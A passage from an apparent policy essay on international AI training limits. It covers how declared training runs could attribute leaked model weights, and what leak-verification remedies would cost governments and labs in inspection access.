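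A list of declared training runs, which would exist only alongside a training limit, would also help establish who was responsible for a leak. If the uploaded model matched a declared run, the developer could not deny having trained it, and the date of the run would narrow down who had worked on it. If it matched none, someone had trained a large model in secret, which theft would not easily explain.

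### What the remedies cost in access

A training limit covers every large collection of chips in a country, including those that serve hospitals and banks. The remedies for leaks concern only laboratories with a model above the line, perhaps fewer than a dozen in each country, but they could be more intrusive there. Monitors of a training limit can count chips and sample their work, and in principle learn little about how a company builds its models. Anyone who checks how a company protects its weights has to study its networks, staff and customers, in the places where the most valuable secrets are kept.

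Negotiators could avoid standing inspections by relying on sealed logs, deposited hashes, prompt notice and an inquiry that starts only after an upload. A government could then go years without admitting a foreign inspector. If a forbidden model appeared, the inquiry would need the kind of access that a training limit requires all the time, and the accused government would have to grant it. If that government refused, q would be close to zero, and only a high charge for victims would deter false claims of theft. The country with the most valuable closed models would then pay that charge most often.
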